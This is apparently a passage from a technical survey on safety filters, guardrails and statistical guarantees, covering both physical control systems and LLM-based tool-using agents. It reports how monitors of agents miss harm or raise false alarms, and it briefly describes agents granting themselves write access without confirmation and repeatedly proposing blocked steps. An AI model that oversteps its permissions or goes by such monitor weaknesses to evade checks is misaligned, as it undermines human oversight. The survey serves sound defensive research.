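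DreamGuard can still give early warnings. On held-out runs from the benchmark that supplied its training data, it intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. On another benchmark, which includes data leaks and unauthorised access, it intervened early in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. Harm in that benchmark often comes with little warning. On the three benchmarks it was not trained on, its false-alarm rate ranged from 9.8% to 29.4%.

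*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard on 75,180 partial runs from simulated tools, all labeled by GPT-5.5. On a benchmark of long computer tasks, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 84.2% to 7.5%. When it could see only the first quarter of each run, the rate was 49.8%. Only one benchmark also measured ordinary tasks, and there the guard left the success rate on those tasks at 68%. The other three results do not show how much harmless work the guard blocked.

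A model's uncertainty signals are also poor predictors of failure midway through a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested these signals on research tasks, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The model's stated confidence scored 0.85 at the end of a run, but no signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through. Agents often switched to a different line of search, which weakened the link between early uncertainty and the final result. A predictor can score well by recognising difficult tasks, so *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model.

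### When stopping is a safe fallback

The closest 2026 work to a safety value learned from agent logs comes from Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They replace the full text history with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access and whether it has confirmation for a change. Failure means that an irreversible harmful action has happened. The risk within k steps is

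risk_k(s) = max over permitted a and plausible P of E_P[ risk_{k−1}(s′) ]

where P gives the chances of each next state, and a plausible P is one that the log does not rule out. Unlike V, this score assumes the worst permitted action, so it limits the harm that any agent behind the filter can do. If the log has too little data on an action, the calculation allows every outcome that an engineer has listed for it. The log therefore needs no failures, but the engineer must know which failures are possible.

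Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a simulated file system, using 4,000 recorded episodes from a scripted agent that never took a harmful route. One version of the filter treated the recorded frequencies as exact, so it estimated zero risk and allowed every action. An adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The cautious version prevented the harm by forbidding only about 4% of possible state-action pairs.

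The same filter then protected seven agents, six of them built on language models, for 150 episodes each. The worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of episodes without the filter, but none of the 1,050 episodes with it ended in harm. The filter blocks a forbidden action and asks the agent for another, and it stops the episode if it blocks four in a row.

For one agent, based on a three-billion-parameter model, the filter raised task success from 3.3% to 38.7%. The agent had been giving itself write access before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked that step, the agent went back and asked for confirmation. A smaller model kept proposing the forbidden step until the filter stopped it, and never completed the task. Blocking can thus lead to recovery if the environment stays unchanged in the meantime and the agent can find another way, but Baheri and Wei have to assume that stopping is always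 safe.

Their yes-or-no facts must also include everything about the past that affects what happens next. When they removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test showed that earlier history still mattered for four of the seven combinations they could check. Such a test can expose a missing fact but cannot prove that none is missing. A learned text encoding can also lose safety-relevant information, as the camera encoders did.

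### Learning to recover

SafePred explains the predicted risk to the agent and asks it to revise its action or plan, rather than only blocking the action. Chen and colleagues trained a small version on 1,500 examples of larger models' predictions from agent runs. They report a safety rate above 97.6% on their two benchmarks.

Later experiments cast doubt on how much the content of such predictions contributes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, required agents to revise actions that a predictor judged risky, then altered the feedback. These are the scores out of 100 for an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B on office-style tasks:

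| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The agent was safest with reversed predictions, apparently largely because it got so little done. A higher safety score therefore does not show that a guardrail has helped an agent recover. On recorded runs, several predictors also missed many more risky steps when predicting further ahead, even where their overall accuracy hardly changed.

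Recorded runs rarely show how an agent would have responded to a correction. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) therefore trains its monitor by trying several pieces of feedback from the same point in a conversation and observing what the assistant does after each. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) defines the value of a partial run as the agent's chance of success if it resumes there. Researchers could measure recovery from harm in a similar way, by restoring a computer to a saved state and trying different fallbacks. The estimate would still depend on which fallbacks they tried, and restoring the computer would not undo effects outside it, such as a sent email.

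Repairing harm after it happens needs a different score from V, because V cannot exceed the margin once the margin is negative, however well the agent cleans up afterwards. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the return to a safe state as a separate task, uses human preferences to choose among repair plans, and provides 50 test scenarios.

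## What can be proved outside the training data

A safety filter has to evaluate actions that do not appear in the recorded trajectories, and good benchmark results do not show how far those evaluations can be trusted. A proof could show this, but it must rely on more than the recorded data.

### Two systems with the same log

Suppose every recorded driver coasted at (2, 2). System A is the usual cart, which can still brake to a stop from there. System B is identical except that the brake jams at exactly (2, 2), so the cart hits the wall. Even if the log contains every other transition a thousand times, it has no example of braking at (2, 2), so it is consistent with both systems.

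Both systems produce the same log, so any learning method gives braking at (2, 2) the same score in both. That score must be wrong in one of them, since a safe rating is wrong in B and an unsafe rating is a false alarm in A. Randomizing the method does not help, because a method that wrongly approves braking in B at most 1% of the time also approves it in A at most 1% of the time. More data help only if they include the missing action.

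A guarantee therefore requires either an assumption that rules out B or a filter that treats the missing action as unsafe. Wang and Zhang, for example, assume that the recorded drivers had at least a minimum probability of making a safe move at every state their proof retains. Treating the missing action as unsafe works only if the machine has another option. At (2, 2) it has none, so the filter must treat that state as unsafe too and brake earlier, at (4, 2).

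### Dense samples and smooth functions

One way to rule out B is to assume that similar states behave alike. If drivers braked successfully at many speeds and distances near (2, 2), a jam only at that point would require an abrupt change in the cart's motion. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a proof for barriers learned from safe demonstrations.

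The barrier condition has to hold throughout a region, but training can check it only at recorded states. Let q(s) be the left side of the condition at state s, using the action recorded at a nearby sample sᵢ. Suppose q changes by at most L per unit of distance, and training makes q at least m at every sample. For any state within distance r of sᵢ,

q(s) ≥ q(sᵢ) − L · ‖s − sᵢ‖ ≥ m − Lr

This is nonnegative if

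r ≤ m / L

The condition therefore holds throughout the region if every state in it lies within m/L of a sample. By the same argument, the barrier is negative in a thin layer around the demonstrations. The samples in that layer are computer-generated, so the log needs no failures. It does need recorded actions, which should show how to move away from danger.

The required number of samples grows quickly. Suppose m = 0.1 and L = 2, so r = 0.05, and each state variable runs from 0 to 1. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, each sample covers an interval of length 0.1 per variable:

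| State variables | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10 billion |

Halving the margin m would multiply the six-variable figure by 64. Grid methods have the same problem. Demonstrations reduce the figure by confining the region to states the expert visits, but the proof then covers only those states.

A larger margin can increase L, because the barrier has to drop more steeply from positive at the demonstrations to negative in the surrounding layer. Robey and colleagues therefore do not require the barrier to be positive at the outermost demonstrations, which makes the certified region smaller.

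They checked every condition of the proof on a system with two state variables, using samples about 0.017 apart. For two simulated aircraft, with six variables, their barriers prevented collisions from every starting position they tried, but these tests don't prove that the barriers are safe.

The proof also assumes known equations of motion. A team that has only recorded trajectories would have to assume a value of L for the motion itself, because no finite set of samples can rule out sharper changes between them.

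### Counting failures in independent tests

An engineer can avoid assumptions about smoothness by testing the finished system. Suppose it fails with probability greater than ε in a run from a random starting state. The probability that N independent runs all succeed is then less than (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). This is no more than β once

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ε

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the formula gives 6.908/0.01, or 691 runs. If all succeed, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that the failure probability is at most 1%, because a system that failed more often would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing all 691.

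The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of state variables, which makes this approach attractive for complex machines. But showing that failures are very rare takes many runs. For example, it takes 6.9 million runs without a failure to show with 99.9% confidence that a system fails at most once in a million runs.

Some failures are acceptable if the engineer also accepts a weaker bound. With k failures in N runs, the bound is the smallest ε for which

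Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from N. One failure in the 691 runs would raise the bound from 1% to 1.33%, and five would raise it to about 2.4%.

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use sampling to correct a learned safety value function. They simulate the learned backup controller from random states whose learned value is above a safety threshold. If any run fails, they raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the starting states of the failed runs. They then sample new states above the raised threshold and repeat the process until a batch has no failures.

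One test used a deliberately undertrained network for a simulated car. The target was for at most 0.1% of the accepted region to be unsafe, with β = 10⁻¹⁶. The paper's formula, a more general bound than the one above, required 75,683 runs per batch. The procedure finished in four rounds with a threshold of 0.37 metres, larger than the obstacle's radius of 0.25 metres. A single state whose safety the network badly overestimates is enough to push the threshold that high.

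Their later paper, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023), uses the formula that allows failures. For three simulated cars with nine state variables in total, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified region by 45%. In a rocket-landing task with no-go zones, no region reached 99.99% at first. The researchers then retrained the value function on the simulated results of its own backup, which made the score describe the installed backup more accurately, and certified a sizable region.

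These percentages measure a share of the region, not the risk from each state in it. The unsafe 0.01% could all lie in one place, such as a narrow gap between two cars. A task policy that keeps steering into that gap would fail far more often than once in 10,000 runs.

### Shifting a threshold with held-out errors

Conformal prediction uses a learned score's errors on held-out data to determine how much to distrust the score. For each of n held-out states, an engineer runs the backup and records how much the learned score exceeded the safety value the backup achieved, or zero if the score was an underestimate.

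If the next state comes from the same source as the n held-out states, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, apart from ties. Let q be the held-out error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The next error then exceeds q with probability at most α. With 99 held-out states and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. The filter then requires a score above q instead of above 0.

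Lin and Bansal prove that certifying a safe set by conformal prediction gives the same bound as counting failures. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so either method gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region is safe. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies Lin and Bansal's correction to a different learned value function.

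The guarantee depends on where the held-out states come from. Suppose an engineer calibrates on states from the whole road, and the filter accepts 100 of the next 1,000. With α = 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 may have errors above q. If the filter accepts all 50, half of the accepted states could be doomed and the guarantee would still hold. Lin and Bansal avoid this by sampling only from the region that the filter accepts.

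The engineer needs a simulator or new runs of the backup to get the errors for this calibration. An ordinary log shows what the recorded drivers achieved, not what the new backup would achieve, so calibrating on it would check the score against the behaviour value V^β.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, had a simulator. They trained five safety filters for a car overtaking on a highway, using the same method but different random starting weights. Each filter had its own value function and backup. They calibrated the thresholds with 10,000 states at α = 0.06, then tested each filter in 50 runs. A run counted as a violation if the car hit another vehicle or left the road:

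| Threshold shift q | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46% |
| 0.87 | 2% |
| 1.04 | 4% |
| 1.16 | 6% |
| 1.61 | 8% |
| 2.37 | 22% |

The filters with the largest safety corrections had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues argue that the most cautious filter switched to its backup too early, while still far from danger, in states that were rare in the backup's training. Another possible reason is that a large correction q indicates a poor value function, which probably came with a poor backup. The results in the table cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

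A second stage tests the finished filter in new runs and uses the number of failures to bound its violation rate. For the best filter, one violation in 50 runs gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 9%. This bound is too optimistic if an engineer used the same runs to pick the best of five filters, because that filter may have done best partly by luck. The chosen filter would need to be tested again in a new set of runs.

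### Why recorded steps are not independent tests

A log of ten runs with 100 steps each contains 1,000 states, but these states are not independent tests. If a run starts on a dry road, all of its steps are probably on a dry road.

Suppose all ten runs are free of failures. Treating the steps as independent would give 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.7% per step. At the same confidence level, treating each run as one test shows only that fewer than half of all runs fail. The second calculation is the valid one if the ten starting conditions were drawn independently.

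Tabbara and colleagues draw one calibration state from each run and discard the rest. Another option is to score each run by its largest error, so that the guarantee covers the whole run. Both methods need many separate runs, and lengthening existing runs does not help.

### How the filter changes the states it meets

Calibration data come from an earlier controller. A newly installed filter changes the actions, and therefore the states that follow. The new errors come from a different distribution than the calibration errors, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds.

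Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct an example in which this turns a perfectly safe system into one that always fails. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must stay nonnegative. The learned model predicts that a positive input u raises x, but the true motion is

ẋ = −(1 + x)u

so a positive input lowers it. The calibration controller always uses u = −0.3, which raises x, and every run is safe. The model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of these runs, so the engineer builds a barrier filter that allows for an error of 1.34.

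To guard against an error that large, the filter applies a strong input, at least 0.84, in the direction that is safe according to the model. This drives x below zero in every run. The model's error is now at least 2.5 from the start, far above the allowance. The calibration was correct for the old controller, but that controller never used inputs like these.

The remedy proposed by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues is to change the filter in small steps and collect new runs after each one. If the current runs give an error bound q, the next filter has to allow for

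q + κ · |new allowance − current allowance|

where κ limits how much the error can grow when the allowance changes. Suppose κ = 0.25, the current allowance is 1.0 and the new runs give q = 1.3. The next allowance is then 1.4, because 1.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.4. This carries the guarantee over to the next filter, but engineers have to know κ, which depends on the smoothness of the true motion. The standard estimate of κ also grows exponentially with the length of a run.

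Other people can add to the shift. If a car starts leaving larger gaps, for example, other drivers may cut in more often. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles it by increasing the safety distance in proportion to how much the policy changes.

A conformal guarantee weakens when the error distribution changes after calibration. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new error distributions assign to the same event. According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the permitted error rate rises from α to about α + 2d − d². With α = 0.05, a shift of d = 0.1 raises it to 0.24. If the filter leads only to situations that never occurred in calibration, d is 1 and the bound is useless.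 Nobody can measure d before running the filter. Cao and Bansal's adaptive radius responds to such shifts during a run but gives no guarantee against crashes.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reuses old data by limiting in advance how far a new policy can depart from a known safe one. The new policy may choose an action at most c times as often as the safe policy does in the same situation. If the safe policy causes harm in 1% of decisions and c = 5, the new one causes harm in at most 5%, provided the mix of situations stays the same. Calibration data determine how large c can be for a given risk limit. The new policy can't take any action that the safe policy never takes, which is how the method handles the gap between systems A and B.

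The method was tested on problems such as medical question answering and the design of biological molecules. Controlling a machine is harder because each action affects the next situation, so the probability ratios multiply along a trajectory. Choosing certain actions 1.1 times as often at each of 100 steps can make a trajectory about 13,800 times as likely.

### Guarantees from the log alone

Two methods from 2026 provide guarantees without a simulator or new runs. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count how often each action in each state led to each next state. They then put an interval around every estimated probability. If the log contains an action N times, the interval extends on each side by

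√( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

where δ is the permitted chance of error for that interval. With δ = 0.001, this is 0.28 after 50 recordings and 0.06 after 1,000. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and blocks any action whose risk of eventual failure exceeds a limit, even with the best choices afterwards.

The engineer has to supply the unsafe states and, as with Baheri and Wei's filter for software agents, a list of each action's possible results. This list is the assumption that distinguishes system A from system B. The shield evaluates an unrecorded action by its worst listed result, so it blocks braking at (2, 2) if the list includes a jammed brake, but can otherwise allow it without any recording of braking there.

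Galesloot and colleagues ran each of their experiments 1,000 times. In the largest, a maze game with about 118,000 states, the ten worst runs with the shield had a better average score than all the runs without it, whatever the size of the log. The method needs a finite list of states, so it does not directly apply to a robot with continuous motion or camera images.

The shield's risk limit also applies to each step separately. With a limit of 20%, the shield can allow an action with a 19% chance of a crash if the machine can stay safe afterwards. A policy that takes such an action ten times in a row has a 12% chance of avoiding a crash. When no action meets the limit, the shield allows those that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies.

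Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, prove a guarantee about the logged runs themselves. They train a scoring model on judgements, made by people or a program, of which of two short clips is safer, and use the scores to select whole runs for a policy to imitate. They then label 200 random runs from the log as safe or unsafe, depending on whether each run's total cost exceeded the limit. A statistical test on these labels certifies with 90% confidence that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe. If no selection passes the test, the procedure issues no certificate.

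This guarantee does not cover unrecorded actions, so it needs no assumption about them. Steps within a run can depend on each other, because each run counts once. But the certificate does not extend to the policy, which can make mistakes that lead to states outside the selected runs. The procedure certified the selection for four of 15 DSRL tasks, and the resulting policies met the cost limit on all four. Across all 15 tasks, 12 policies met the limit. On a swimming task without a certificate, the average cost was 59, against a limit of 20.

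### What each guarantee requires

| Method | Failures in the log | Recorded actions | Coverage | Simulator or new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense samples and smoothness | No | Yes | Dense throughout the certified region | No, but known equations of motion |
| Failure counting | No | No | Starting states like those in use | Yes, with the finished system |
| Conformal threshold | No | No | Calibration states like those in use | Yes, with the backup |
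| Repeated recalibration | No | No | Starting states like those in use | Yes, after every change |
| Limited policy change | No, but harm labels | Yes, with their probabilities | Every action the new policy may take | No, if the old policy's data are available |
| Shield from counts | No, but known unsafe states | Yes | Many recordings of each useful action | No, but known possible transitions |
| Certified selection of runs | No, but 200 labelled runs | Only for imitation | Enough safe runs to select | No |

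The entries describe what each proof needs. Training the score in the first place may need more, as EigenSafe does with failure labels.

New runs are evidence only about the system that produced them. If one of the 691 test runs ends in a crash and the engineer raises the threshold in response, the filter has changed, and its count of test runs restarts at zero.
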